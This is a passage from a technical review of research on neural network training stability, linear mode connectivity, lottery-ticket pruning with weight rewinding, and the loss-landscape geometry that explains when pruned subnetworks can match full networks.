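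Adding the usual nonlinearity raised the barriers in deeper networks, even with SGD. With a single hidden layer, copies trained with SGD stayed connected, while those trained with Adam at its higher learning rate had a barrier of 2.86 points. Learning-rate warmup over the first 5% of training cut this to 0.23 points, which again suggests that the cause lies near the start of training. Harder image datasets also raised the barriers.

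Kwok and colleagues tested residual networks with different settings and at several moments in training. Stability improved when they lengthened warmup from 2% to 20% of training, and improved most when they replaced ResNet-20 with a wider network of only eight layers. Combining the two changes helped further, but disturbances at step 0 still caused barriers. Adam made the networks less stable here too.

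The evidence on batch size is inconsistent. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, so they should keep copies together, and the main text of *The Butterfly Effect* lists them among the settings that improve stability. But its appendix reports higher barriers with larger batches. Kwok and colleagues cite Altıntaş and colleagues in support of larger batches, but the cited paper found no significant effect of batch size. The main text and appendix of *The Butterfly Effect* also conflict on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

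### Different pictures, same noise

SGD noise changes the order in which a network sees its training images. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) instead trained two copies of a network on different images. They randomly split MNIST and CIFAR-10 into two halves with equal shares of each label, and trained one copy on each half from the same starting weights. They fixed the shuffling so that both copies saw different images but the same labels in the same order.

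Training copies on different random halves of one collection, in batches of 32 pictures, put barriers between the deeper networks, while networks with one hidden layer stayed connected. The halves differ only by chance, although Hepburn and colleagues call the difference a covariate shift, meaning a change in the kind of pictures. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training on separate samples of similar pictures can put a barrier between two copies than that a change in subject matter does.

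They treat the difference in data as another source of gradient noise, and estimate the scale of such noise with an existing formula:

noise scale = learning rate × (number of training pictures ÷ batch size − 1)

With 25,000 pictures and a learning rate of 0.001, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 lowers the noise scale from 0.78 to 0.048. In line with the formula, larger batches and lower learning rates reduced the barriers between ResNets trained on separate halves of MNIST until the copies were connected. Deeper ResNets had higher barriers under the same settings.

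However, larger batches and lower learning rates also left the ResNets and VGG networks with a higher training loss. Networks that have trained less have had less opportunity to separate, so lower noise may not be the only reason the barriers were smaller.

The content of the data mattered more when Hepburn and colleagues gave the halves different mixtures of labels. One half held 20% of the pictures from five classes and 80% of those from the other five, and the second half held the rest. They chose a batch size and learning rate at which ResNets had stayed connected on balanced halves, even with different SGD noise. On the unbalanced halves, the ResNets and deeper VGGs separated, while simple fully connected networks and an 11-layer VGG stayed connected. All these copies split at step 0, so the experiments can't show whether some shared training would have kept the ResNets connected.

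### Pretrained networks and language models

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network on a new task. If only untrained networks are sensitive to disturbances, pretraining should remove that sensitivity, and in small image classifiers it did. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, then did the reverse. After full pretraining, disturbances of up to 1% produced loss barriers of at most 0.01. After only 0.24% of pretraining, the network was nearly as sensitive as an untrained one.

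The fully pretrained copies still moved apart. In the runs pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a disturbance of 0.001% at the start of fine-tuning left the copies 39.4 units apart, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart. There was no measurable barrier between the copies in either case.

Longer pretraining did not always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a language model with published checkpoints from its pretraining, starting from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000. On two tasks that test inference between sentences, the last checkpoint gave the highest barriers but also the best test accuracy after fine-tuning, so low stability did not mean a poor result. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, and it too became less stable with more pretraining.

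A similar pattern appeared in two image Transformers with 86 million weights each. The one with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the other's. So the effect is not limited to language models, though this comparison involves only two models. Kwok and colleagues suspect that long training fits a model so closely to its original data that it becomes fragile, but they did not test this. Each fine-tuning result is an average of only two runs.

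These experiments concern fine-tuning, and there is little direct evidence about stability during language model pretraining. The closest is Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 experiment, in which replacing one row of text at step 200 left only a small barrier. The replacement resembles a batch perturbation because it changed the batch's gradient by about 2% of the gradient's size. The learning rate also reached its peak at step 200.

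Speck and Shepard used three passages in the replaced row, two of ordinary prose and one of random characters, with eight random seeds for each. Fifty steps later, models trained on a prose passage predicted it measurably better than models not trained on it, but this advantage was no longer detectable by the end of training. The choice of passage had no detectable effect on the barriers, although the random characters changed the gradient by about 10% more. By the middle of training, the distance between the copies' weights had reached 92% of its final value.

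Tolerating a small disturbance 2% of the way through training is consistent with what Kwok and colleagues found in ResNet-20. But Speck and Shepard made every replacement at step 200, with no comparison at step 0, so their results can't show that GPT-2 was more sensitive earlier.

Other work at this scale compares models that never shared any training. PolyPythias (2025), which Speck and Shepard cite as a precedent, consists of fifty language-model training runs with different random seeds. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* measures barriers between independently trained public models. Such comparisons can show how far apart separate runs end up, but finding when a run becomes stable requires copies made from that run at several steps.

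## When can a pruned network be rewound and still train to full accuracy?

Frankle and colleagues also applied the two-copy test to pruned networks and checked whether the pruned network could train alone to full accuracy from the same checkpoint. In several networks, both results changed at nearly the same point in training, which is why studies of early training often use pruning and linear mode connectivity together.

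### The procedure, line by line

The masks come from iterative magnitude pruning (IMP). For a training run of T steps and a rewind point k, it goes as follows:

1. Draw random starting weights and a mask of all ones, which keeps every weight.
2. Train the full network for k steps and save its weights, Wk.
3. Apply the mask to Wk and train the result from step k to step T.
4. Among the weights that remain, find the 20% closest to zero at step T and set their mask entries to zero.
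5. Throw away the trained values and return to line 3 with the new mask, until few enough weights remain.

The output is the mask and Wk. In the first round the mask removes nothing, so line 3 finishes an ordinary training run. Line 4 compares weights across the whole network, so some layers can lose a much larger share of their weights than others. Frankle and Carbin had instead removed a fixed share from each layer of LeNet.

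Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, leaving 80% after the first round, 64% after the second and 51.2% after the third. After eight rounds, 16.8% (0.8⁸) remain, or about 46,000 weights in ResNet-20. Those eight rounds of training only find the mask. A ninth run tests whether the subnetwork reaches full accuracy, and instability analysis needs a tenth to train a second copy. Pruning VGG-16 to 1.5% of its weights takes about nineteen rounds.

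Every round starts from the rewind point, so each choice of k needs its own set of rounds and produces its own mask. Networks rewound to k = 0 and k = 500 therefore differ in their masks as well as their early weights.

These experiments require a lot of compute. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, ran 25 rounds per experiment on ResNet-20, at about half an hour per round. One of their plots required 1,800 training runs and 37 days of GPU time. They estimated that a minimal version of that plot for ResNet-50 on ImageNet would occupy their two GPUs for more than 350 days.

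Frankle and colleagues reduced the computation needed on ImageNet by pruning in one shot. They trained the network once, removed 70% of the weights in a single step and rewound the rest. One-shot pruning can't remove as many weights as iterative pruning without losing accuracy. On LeNet, Frankle and Carbin found that one-shot subnetworks stayed above the full network's accuracy down to 5.2% of weights remaining, compared with 3.6% for iterative pruning. The ImageNet results below therefore come from milder pruning with a cruder method.

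### The mask comes from the end of training

IMP chooses which weights to keep by their magnitude at step T, then applies the resulting mask to the weights from step k. Someone who stopped training at step 500 would therefore have the weights W500 but not the mask.

When a subnetwork rewound to step 500 trains to full accuracy, this shows that it was trainable at step 500, but not that anyone could have identified it then. Frankle and colleagues describe the experiment as simulating pruning at step k, with a mask that takes many complete training runs to produce. Researchers have proposed methods that prune at initialization without information from such runs, but Maene and colleagues cite a comparison in which those methods did significantly worse than IMP.

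### Two controls

The first control tests whether any subnetwork of the same size would also train to full accuracy. It uses a random mask that keeps as many weights in each layer as the IMP mask does, and training starts from the same Wk. If this subnetwork falls short while the IMP subnetwork succeeds, neither the IMP subnetwork's size nor the way IMP divides the surviving weights among layers can explain its success.

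The second control, which Frankle and Carbin had used on LeNet, keeps the IMP mask and draws fresh random weights. If the resulting network doesn't train to full accuracy, the connections alone aren't enough, though they can still help. In their networks with two and four convolutional layers, accuracy with fresh weights at first held steady or rose as they pruned more.

Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, argue that the second control also makes the mask look less useful than it is. A mask identifies neurons by position. A position that held a stripe detector in the original network may hold something different in a network trained from other random weights, in which case the mask keeps the wrong connections. To correct for this, they trained two full networks from different random weights, matched their neurons by the similarity of their activations,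 and reordered the first network's mask to fit the second.

On ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10, the reordered mask gave better accuracy than the original order at every network width and rewind point tested, and the advantage grew with sparsity. But the reordered mask didn't work well from k = 0 either, and finding the right order required training the second network to the end. So some of the pattern's value carries over to other random weights, but rewinding is still needed.

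A winning ticket's accuracy can also depend on how many weights it keeps in each layer. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) repeats the controls on Bayesian networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. In ResNet-18 and VGG-11, fresh weights gave accuracy comparable to the winning ticket's, and so did a mask redrawn at random within each layer. Shuffles that changed each layer's share of the weights removed the advantage. In ViT-tiny, a small image Transformer, even the controls that preserved those shares did clearly worse than the winning ticket. A researcher whose random masks ignored the shares could therefore credit IMP with finding special connections when it had mainly found how many weights to keep in each layer. Frankle and colleagues avoid this mistake because their random masks preserve the shares.

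### Rewinding to step 0

Frankle and colleagues first set k = 0, as in the original lottery ticket experiment. They tested nine settings, including ResNet-20 and VGG-16 trained with a low learning rate (0.01 instead of 0.1) or with warmup over the first 30,000 of 63,000 steps. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three initializations.

| Network | Weights remaining | Full network | IMP mask, original weights | Random mask | IMP mask, fresh weights |
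|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3.5% | 98.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| ResNet-20 | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| ResNet-20, low rate | 8.6% | 88.8 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-20, warmup | 8.6% | 89.7 | 89.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| VGG-16 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| VGG-16, low rate | 5.5% | 91.7 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| VGG-16, warmup | 1.5% | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 30% | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 73.4 |
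| Inception-v3 | 30% | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 75.5 |

In four settings, the IMP subnetwork was less accurate than the full network, by 3.2 points for standard ResNet-20, 2.8 for VGG-16, and 2.4 each for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. In all four, subnetworks with fresh weights came within 0.3 points of those with their original starting values, so keeping the original values gave almost no benefit.

Frankle and colleagues write that the failed subnetworks were no more accurate than either control, but the VGG-16 subnetworks beat the random-mask control by 1.5 points, so the choice of mask did help slightly in that network. The gap is well outside the noise, since every standard deviation was below 0.2.

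LeNet and the four modified versions all came within 0.2 points of their full networks, and they beat both controls by 0.7 to 4.3 points.

A "matching" subnetwork only has to be as accurate as the full network trained under the same settings. With the low learning rate, the full ResNet-20 reaches just 88.8%, so a subnetwork at 89.0% succeeds. The standard subnetwork fails at 88.5% because the full network is more accurate under standard settings. The low-rate subnetwork has about half as many weights as the standard one, but the low rate also made its target much easier to reach. VGG-16 with warmup is a more convincing success because warmup lowered the full network's accuracy by only 0.3 points.

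### When the subnetworks become stable

Frankle and colleagues then trained two copies of each step-0 subnetwork under different SGD noise. The five IMP subnetworks that matched the full network's accuracy were all stable, and the four that failed to match it were all unstable. Outside LeNet, the controls were unstable in every setting, and error on the linear path between their copies approached the level of random guessing. A low learning rate or warmup was therefore not enough to stabilize a sparse network, which also needed the IMP mask and the original weights.

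They then moved the rewind point later for the four networks that had failed. All four subnetworks became stable, and each matched the full network's accuracy at nearly the same rewind point at which it became stable. The table compares these points with the ones at which the unpruned networks became stable.

| Network | Weights remaining | Subnetwork stable from | Share of training done | Full network stable from |
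|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 16.8% | step 500 | 0.8% | step 2,000 |
| VGG-16 | 1.5% | step 1,000 | 1.6% | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 30% | epoch 5 | 5.5% | epoch 18 |
| Inception-v3 | 30% | epoch 6 | 3.5% | epoch 28 |

Three of the four subnetworks became stable well before their full networks. Frankle and colleagues say all four did, but by their own figures VGG-16 and its subnetwork became stable at the same step. Having fewer weights can't explain the earlier stability, because random masks of the same size produced no stable subnetworks of these four networks at any rewind point.

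At these points the full networks were still well short of their final accuracy. ResNet-20 misclassified about 30% of test images at step 500, against 8.3% at the end of training, and Inception-v3 about 40% at epoch 6, against 22%. (For VGG-16 at step 1,000, the paper's appendix gives 35% in one passage and 20% in another.) In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle and colleagues saw essentially no further improvement from rewinding ResNet-20 subnetworks to points later than k = 2,000.

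Unstable subnetworks also did worse on the pictures they had trained on. Subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 rewound to step 0 never reached zero training error, while those rewound to a stable point did. So a sparse network that starts too early can't fully fit its training data, and it also generalizes worse to new pictures.

Unlike in full networks, the distance between two copies of an IMP subnetwork dropped when the subnetwork became stable and then levelled off. For ResNet-20, it settled at about 25% of the distance the subnetwork travelled during training.

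### How sparse the network has to be

Frankle and colleagues chose the sparsities above because they were the highest at which IMP found a matching subnetwork for at least one rewind point. This choice makes the contrast with the controls as sharp as possible, but the close agreement between stability and accuracy therefore comes from specially chosen sparsities. To test a wider range, they repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at many sparsities, counting a subnetwork as matching if it lost less than 0.2 points of accuracy. The results fall into three ranges.

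| Which subnetworks can match | ResNet-20, weights remaining | VGG-16, weights remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Random and IMP | above 80% | above 16.8% |
| IMP only | 80% to 13.4% | 16.8% to 1.2% |
| Neither | below 13.4% | below 1.2% |

In the first range, the network has so many spare weights that it hardly matters which ones are pruned. VGG-16 can lose more than 80% of its weights before the choice matters, so finding a subnetwork that trains to full accuracy with 30% of the weights is little evidence that the subnetwork is special.

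The middle range is where IMP masks make a difference, but stability and full accuracy coincide in only part of it, between 51.2% and 13.4% of weights remaining in ResNet-20 and between 6.9% and 1.5% in VGG-16. At the lightly pruned end, a subnetwork can probably reach full accuracy without being stable because it has lost few weights and behaves much like the full network. The full ResNet-20 trains to full accuracy from step 0, although it isn't stable until step 2,000.

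In the last range, none of the rewind points tested was late enough for the subnetworks to train to full accuracy. The subnetworks' error still fell when they became stable.

As Frankle and colleagues removed more weights, the step at which IMP subnetworks became stable came earlier at first, then stayed level, and finally moved later. With random masks, it only moved later, until the subnetworks were no longer stable from any rewind point.

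They had no computing time to repeat the survey on ImageNet, where each network has a single data point. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) later used a different, gradual method to prune ResNet-50 to 20% of its weights, then rewound it to step 5,000. The subnetwork reached 75.75% accuracy, compared with 76.75% for the full network and about 70.6% for sparse networks that started from random weights, so rewinding recovered most of the lost accuracy at that sparsity.

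### Does stability cause success?

The simplest explanation is that SGD noise keeps the sparse network from reaching full accuracy. If noise can still push the network into different regions of the loss landscape, it may also keep the network from settling into a good one. In support of this, the low learning rate and warmup that Frankle and Carbin introduced to make IMP work also turned out to make the subnetworks stable to SGD noise. They introduced these changes before anyone had connected IMP with linear mode connectivity.

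But some subnetworks are stable and still don't match the full network's accuracy. Error rises only slightly between copies of a randomly pruned LeNet, yet they are less accurate than the full network. Subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 trained at a low learning rate are stable at every rewind point but stop matching at the latest ones. Full networks, by contrast, reach full accuracy from step 0 without being stable. At most, these experiments support the claim that a very sparse network with an IMP mask must be stable to match.

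The comparison also rests on few networks. Only four changed from unstable to stable as the rewind point moved, and six of the nine settings are versions of two networks. The exact agreement also depends on the cut-offs. If the cut-off for a stable barrier were 1 point instead of 2, some subnetworks would count as stable only from a later rewind point, while their accuracy would stay the same.

A deeper problem is that moving the rewind point changes many things at once. Between step 0 and step 500, ResNet-20's weights grow, its accuracy rises and the curvature of its loss changes. IMP also finds a different mask when it rewinds to step 500 instead of step 0. Anything that improves over those steps will correlate with both stability and the pruned network's final accuracy. To find out whether stability itself matters, a researcher has to keep the rewind point fixed and change stability some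 other way.

### Making the training stable instead

Maene and colleagues reduced SGD noise by enlarging the batches. If a single batch held the entire training set, data augmentation would be the only remaining source of this noise. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and always rewound to step 0.

With the usual batch size of 128, IMP subnetworks did no better than the same masks with newly initialized weights. With batches of 1,024 or 2,048, they did better. This advantage appeared at a batch size of around 512, as the barrier between copies fell. Ten epochs of warmup also helped at that size, but made little difference with very large batches, presumably because training was already stable.

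Conv-4, a small convolutional network, is normally stable from step 0. When small batches, strong weight decay and a longer period at the highest learning rate made it unstable, iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) stopped finding winning tickets. IMP found them again once training was made stable.

Maene and colleagues conclude that a failure to find winning tickets reflects the training method and doesn't mean the network has none. Their evidence for this is good for ResNet-20. They rewound to random weights every time, so the early state of the weights can't have made the difference.

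The result is weaker evidence that less noise was the reason. The researchers kept the number of epochs fixed, so a network trained with batches of 2,048 took a sixteenth as many steps as one trained with batches of 128. They note that these networks stay closer to their initial weights. As Liu and colleagues suggested, that alone could make the initial weights matter more. Hepburn and colleagues' batch-size results are open to a similar doubt. The large-batch subnetworks were also less accurate than those that Frankle and colleagues obtained by rewinding to a later step.

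The paper's abstract refers to "large networks", but the clear results come from ResNet-20 and networks of at most 2.4 million weights. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Maene and colleagues had the compute for only one comparison. They cut the learning rate from 0.4 to 0.1, and the accuracy gap between the subnetwork and the full network narrowed from 2.4 to 2.0 points, while the full network lost 4 points of accuracy. The figures for the higher rate came from Frankle and colleagues, who used a slightly different version of the network and perhaps slightly different images, so the 0.4-point change is very weak evidence that a lower learning rate narrows the gap.

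They also suggest that Adam might stabilize training, and point out that Chen and colleagues found winning tickets without rewinding in BERT, a language model trained with Adam. But that BERT was already pretrained, so it didn't start from random weights. Altıntaş and colleagues and Kwok and colleagues later found that Adam makes copies more likely to separate in image classifiers.

### Keeping a network away from its earlier solutions

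The most informative experiment in Maene and colleagues' paper changes neither the batch size nor the rewind point. In each round of IMP, they added a term to the loss that pushed the network away from the solutions of all previous rounds:

extra loss = λ × average of (cosine similarity to each earlier solution)²

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. With λ = 2, training ended in a solution roughly perpendicular to every earlier one. ResNet-20 then had no winning tickets, even with large batches, and its IMP subnetworks did about as badly as subnetworks with the same masks and fresh weights. The extra term didn't noticeably harm the networks with fresh weights, so it wasn't simply making training harder. LeNet and Conv-4 gave similar results. When the term covered only the most recent solution, the network returned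 to the solution before that.

Iterative magnitude pruning normally fails to find winning tickets under small-batch training. Using a negative λ, which pulls the network towards its earlier solutions, let it find them, though they were not as good as those from rewinding.

These results suggest that a rewound subnetwork succeeds by returning to roughly the solution from which IMP derived its mask. Stability would then matter because a noisy run can't return to that solution. At the usual batch size, the solutions from successive pruning rounds were almost perpendicular to one another, but with batches of 1,024 or more, the angle between them was small.

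Evci and colleagues had already proposed this explanation, and they tested it by comparing subnetworks with the pruned network that had supplied the mask. After training, a LeNet-5 subnetwork with 5% of its weights remaining was 8.0 units from that network if it started from the original weights, and 25.6 units away if it started from fresh ones. For ResNet-50, the distance was 39 for a subnetwork rewound to step 2,000 and 216 for one with fresh weights. The straight line from the rewound subnetworks to the pruned network had no loss barrier, but the line from those with fresh weights had one.

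They checked one sparsity per network. Maene and colleagues tested many sparsities in ResNet-20, using batches of 2,048, and found that the solutions from successive pruning rounds were linearly connected only at medium sparsities. When very few or very many weights had been removed, there was a barrier between the solutions, although the angle between them stayed small. A network can therefore return to a similar solution without returning to the same low-error region.

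Stability and success may also share a cause. Each layer's weights form a matrix whose top singular vectors are the input and output directions along which the layer acts most strongly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that lottery tickets approximate the top singular vectors of the fully trained network, and that averaging the weights of two distant checkpoints works best when the checkpoints share those vectors. If these directions settle early in training, that could make a network both stable and ready for pruning. But this evidence is also correlational, and large batches made IMP work from untrained weights.

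## What does a pruning mask found at the end tell a network near the start?

Masks from iterative magnitude pruning succeed at rewind points where random masks fail, so the pruning masks must carry some information from the end of training back to the beginning. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) investigated what that information is and concluded that the mask limits training to a small set of directions that still lead to the low-error region where the previous round of pruning ended.

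### A mask as a set of allowed directions

A network with three weights is a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis per weight. The mask (1, 0, 1) holds the second weight at zero, so training can move the network only within the plane of the first and third axes. Removing another weight leaves a line. Similarly, a mask that keeps d of a network's D weights confines training to a flat d-dimensional space. Paul and colleagues call this an axial subspace, because it runs along the axes. Each round of pruning moves to a smaller subspace inside the previous one.

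Whether a subnetwork can match the full network then depends on whether its subspace still contains a good enough set of weights. Paul and colleagues look for such weights near the solution from the previous round. Around any trained network w, they define a set of weights w′ that meet two conditions:

- the error of w′ is at most ε above the error of w
- the straight line from w to w′ has no error barrier

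They call this a linearly connected sublevel set, or LCS-set. They set ε to the standard deviation of the error among independently trained full networks, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't count as a loss of accuracy. No member of the set has a barrier on the straight line between it and w, but two members may have a barrier between them, just as two people in different corners of a star-shaped room may not see each other even though someone at the centre can see both.

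They hypothesize that a round of pruning finds a matching subnetwork if and only if the new subspace passes through the LCS-set of the current matching solution.

### Solutions from successive rounds

Paul and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round and repeating every experiment four times. Only the latest of the three rewind points they tried for each network gave matching subnetworks at high sparsity.

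| Network and pictures | Training steps | Rewind points tested | Latest point as share of training | Pruning rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 62,400 | 0, 250 and 2,000 | 3% | 12 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78,125 | 0, 400 and 3,200 | 4% | 15 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15,970 | 0, 1,250 and 5,000 | 31% | 12 |

The ImageNet rewind point is hardly near the start of training. Paul and colleagues used a shortened training recipe that warmed up the learning rate over the first 5,000 steps, so the successful rewind point came when the learning rate had just reached its peak.

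At higher sparsities, the solutions from two successive rounds were linearly connected if and only if they were matching. With the earlier rewind points, successive solutions were neither matching nor linearly connected. With the latest rewind point, they were both until the network became too sparse to match, and then they were no longer linearly connected either.

The rule doesn't hold for lightly pruned networks. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, a small barrier separated the full network's solution from the first pruned network's, although both were equally accurate. The full network wasn't yet stable at those rewind points, so retraining could end in a different region. With 80% of its weights left, the subnetwork could still find a good solution in that region.

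There may also be a barrier on the straight line between a very sparse solution and the one from which pruning began, even if each solution along the way is linearly connected to the next. In ResNet-50, each matching subnetwork was connected to the next, but there was a barrier between the earliest and the last. This effect was more extreme in ResNet-18.

Paul and colleagues also mapped the test error on two-dimensional slices through the landscape, each containing the solution from one round, that solution with the next mask applied, and the solution after retraining. In early rounds, setting the smallest fifth of the weights to zero left the network inside the LCS-set, so it was still accurate before retraining. In later rounds, pruning moved the network outside the set and retraining brought it back. Once matching failed, the network was still outside after retraining.

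They take that failure to mean that the subspace no longer passes through the set. But the subspace could still pass through the set without training finding it, and the slices can't rule this out because each covers only two of a great many dimensions.

The result also depends on measuring test error. In *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) instead measured the training loss of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and found a barrier between successive solutions. They argue that a barrier must exist because SGD would otherwise have gone straight to the sparser solution. This doesn't follow, since a path of constant loss has no slope to move the weights along it, but the barrier they measured still qualifies the result. Both findings can be true, since the loss can rise without the error rising. However, SGD follows the training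 loss, so constant test error along the line between two solutions doesn't show that training could move freely between them.

Adnan and colleagues report a closer connection than Paul and colleagues found. Mixing two networks' weights tends to shrink the spread of the mixture's activations, a problem known as variance collapse. Adnan and colleagues corrected this with REPAIR, which rescales the activations, and the barrier between the full network and its pruned versions then stayed small up to 90% sparsity. They conclude that all these solutions lie in one region. But a rescaled mixture is no longer a plain average of two networks, so this test is more lenient than the one Paul and colleagues used.

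The geometric account would also explain why Adnan and colleagues had to reorder a mask to suit different random weights, since those weights lead to a different region. *Sparse Weight Averaging with Multiple Particles for Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2023) cites the connections as a reason to average the weights of sparse networks.

### How training finds its way back

A subspace may contain a good solution that training never reaches. Paul and colleagues therefore asked why a subnetwork restarted from the rewind point returns to the previous round's region.

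They treated pruning as a disturbance. Applying the next mask at the rewind point moves the network by setting another fifth of the remaining weights to zero. For comparison, they moved the rewound network the same distance in a random direction, without removing any weights, and trained it to the end. They then measured the error halfway between the resulting network and the solution from undisturbed training.

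Whenever pruning produced a matching subnetwork, the randomly displaced network also ended up linearly connected to the original solution. This test is stricter than testing stability under SGD noise, because it changes the starting weights as well as the later batches. The result agrees with the finding by Kwok and colleagues that networks tolerate larger disturbances as training goes on.

On this account, a round of pruning succeeds only if the mask's subspace intersects the region and the network at the rewind point is robust enough to small changes that training still ends in that region. A late rewind point can't make up for a mask whose subspace misses the region.

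The full network was again an exception. A random displacement at its rewind point led to a much higher barrier than the first round of pruning did, even though both moved the weights equally far. Pruning therefore disturbs the network less than the distance it moves the weights would suggest, and Paul and colleagues leave the reason open.

### Why pruning has to be gradual

Paul and colleagues use an earlier result to explain why one-step pruning can't go as far as repeated pruning. In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained small image classifiers along a limited number of random directions. A network with 272,000 weights, for example, might move in only 1,000 directions, each of which changes many weights at once. As Larsen and colleagues allowed more directions, the chance of reaching a given loss jumped from almost 0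 to almost 1.

The reason for the threshold can be seen in three-dimensional space, where two random lines almost always miss each other but a random line and plane almost always meet, because the dimensions of the line and the plane add up to three. To apply this reasoning to a low-loss region, Larsen and colleagues assign it an effective dimension based on how large it looks from the starting point. They compare the problem to trying to see the moon by looking in a random direction at the night sky, which is more likely to work when the moon is closer.

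To measure this apparent size, they project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting point and compute the projection's Gaussian width. This width is half the projection's average extent along random directions, scaled so that a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 has a squared width of about d. The squared width of the projection is the region's effective dimension. By a theorem of Yehoram Gordon, a random subspace almost certainly misses the region if the subspace's dimension and the region's effective dimension add up to clearly less than D. If the sum is greater than D, the subspace very probably hits the region, provided the region has a suitable shape.

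The threshold has a simple approximation if the landscape is a quadratic bowl. Let λᵢ be the curvature in direction i. The settings with a loss of at most ε then form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball whose radius in that direction is:

rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ)

So the region is long where the loss is flat and short where it is sharply curved. From a distance R, a radius rᵢ looks about rᵢ/√(R² + rᵢ²) long. Squaring these apparent lengths and adding them gives the effective dimension, and the random subspace needs about this many dimensions to hit the region:

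d* = D − Σ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²)

A very flat direction adds almost 1 to the sum and a very sharp one adds almost nothing. Suppose a network has 100 weights, with 90 flat directions for which r² = 9R² and 10 sharp ones for which r² = R²/9. Each flat direction adds 0.9 and each sharp one 0.1, so the sum is 81 + 1 = 82 and d* is 18. With 50 directions of each kind, the sum is 45 + 5 = 50 and d* is 50. In the first case, one round could remove up to about 82% of the weights, but in the second only about 50%. (These numbers are invented.)

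The example keeps R fixed, but removing more weights moves the network further from its solution. If R doubled in the first case while the region stayed the same, d* would rise from 18 to about 37. A large cut therefore both leaves fewer dimensions and raises the number needed. The landscape also becomes sharper as the network becomes sparser, so later rounds can remove a smaller share than early ones.

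Paul and colleagues compared this prediction with actual pruning. They estimated the curvature around trained subnetworks of ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, removed between 10% and 90% of the remaining weights and retrained. The formula predicted fairly well whether random pruning would still give a matching subnetwork.

Removing the smallest weights sometimes worked beyond the predicted limit. Small weights keep R short, but that doesn't explain the extra pruning because the formula already accounts for it. In slices of the error landscape, shrinking the smallest weights to zero also followed a flatter direction than pruning at random. Pruning methods from around 1990 calculated second derivatives to look for such flat directions. Magnitude pruning seems to find them without that calculation, but nobody has explained why small weights should lie along them.

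The theory agrees with the random pruning results better than its assumptions would suggest. It treats the loss landscape as an exact quadratic bowl, although pruning can move a network well outside the region where that holds. It also assumes that the subspace is randomly oriented, while a mask can only choose subspaces aligned with the weight axes. The formula gives an approximate upper limit for d*, because an ellipsoid looks somewhat larger from outside than the calculation allows. Paul and colleagues also had to convert between training loss, which they used to estimate curvature, and test error, which they used to define matching.

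Paul and colleagues used this account to prune in fewer rounds. Before each round, they searched for the largest cut that kept the network within a low-loss region without retraining, and never removed less than 20%. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 then reached 9% of weights remaining in 7 rounds instead of 11, with no loss of accuracy. The reduction was smaller on ImageNet, because 20% was already close to the best choice in the early rounds.

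Larsen and colleagues also offer a possible reason why later rewind points work better. Training the full network for 4 to 16 steps before restricting training to random directions lowered the number of directions needed to reach high accuracy. They suggest that those steps bring the network closer to the low-loss region, and that rewinding may work in a similar way. Their lottery ticket experiments don't test this, because they rewound every ticket to step 0.

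### Three ways to retrain

A pruned network can be retrained without returning it to its early weights. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) compares three ways to retrain one for t epochs.

| Method | Starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight rewinding | Values from t epochs before the end | Repeats the schedule of the last t epochs |
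| Learning-rate rewinding | Final trained values | Repeats the schedule of the last t epochs |
| Fine-tuning | Final trained values | Stays at the low final rate |

The experiments so far use weight rewinding. *Reproducibility Study* (2021) describes learning-rate rewinding as this method's limiting case, in which the rewind point is the end of training but retraining still lasts a full run.

Renda and colleagues tested GNMT, a translation model with 165 million weights, and three residual networks on images. Weight rewinding was more accurate than fine-tuning on all four, and learning-rate rewinding matched or slightly outperformed weight rewinding. After repeated pruning and learning-rate rewinding, ResNet-50 kept its full accuracy on ImageNet with 16.8% of its weights.

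When networks were pruned in one step, both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning on every network tested, as long as retraining lasted between 25% and 90% of the original training time. For weight rewinding, this means starting from weights saved between 10% and 75% of the way through training. An early rewind point is therefore not especially good for accuracy. It is scientifically interesting because it shows how little training a network needs before the mask starts to work.

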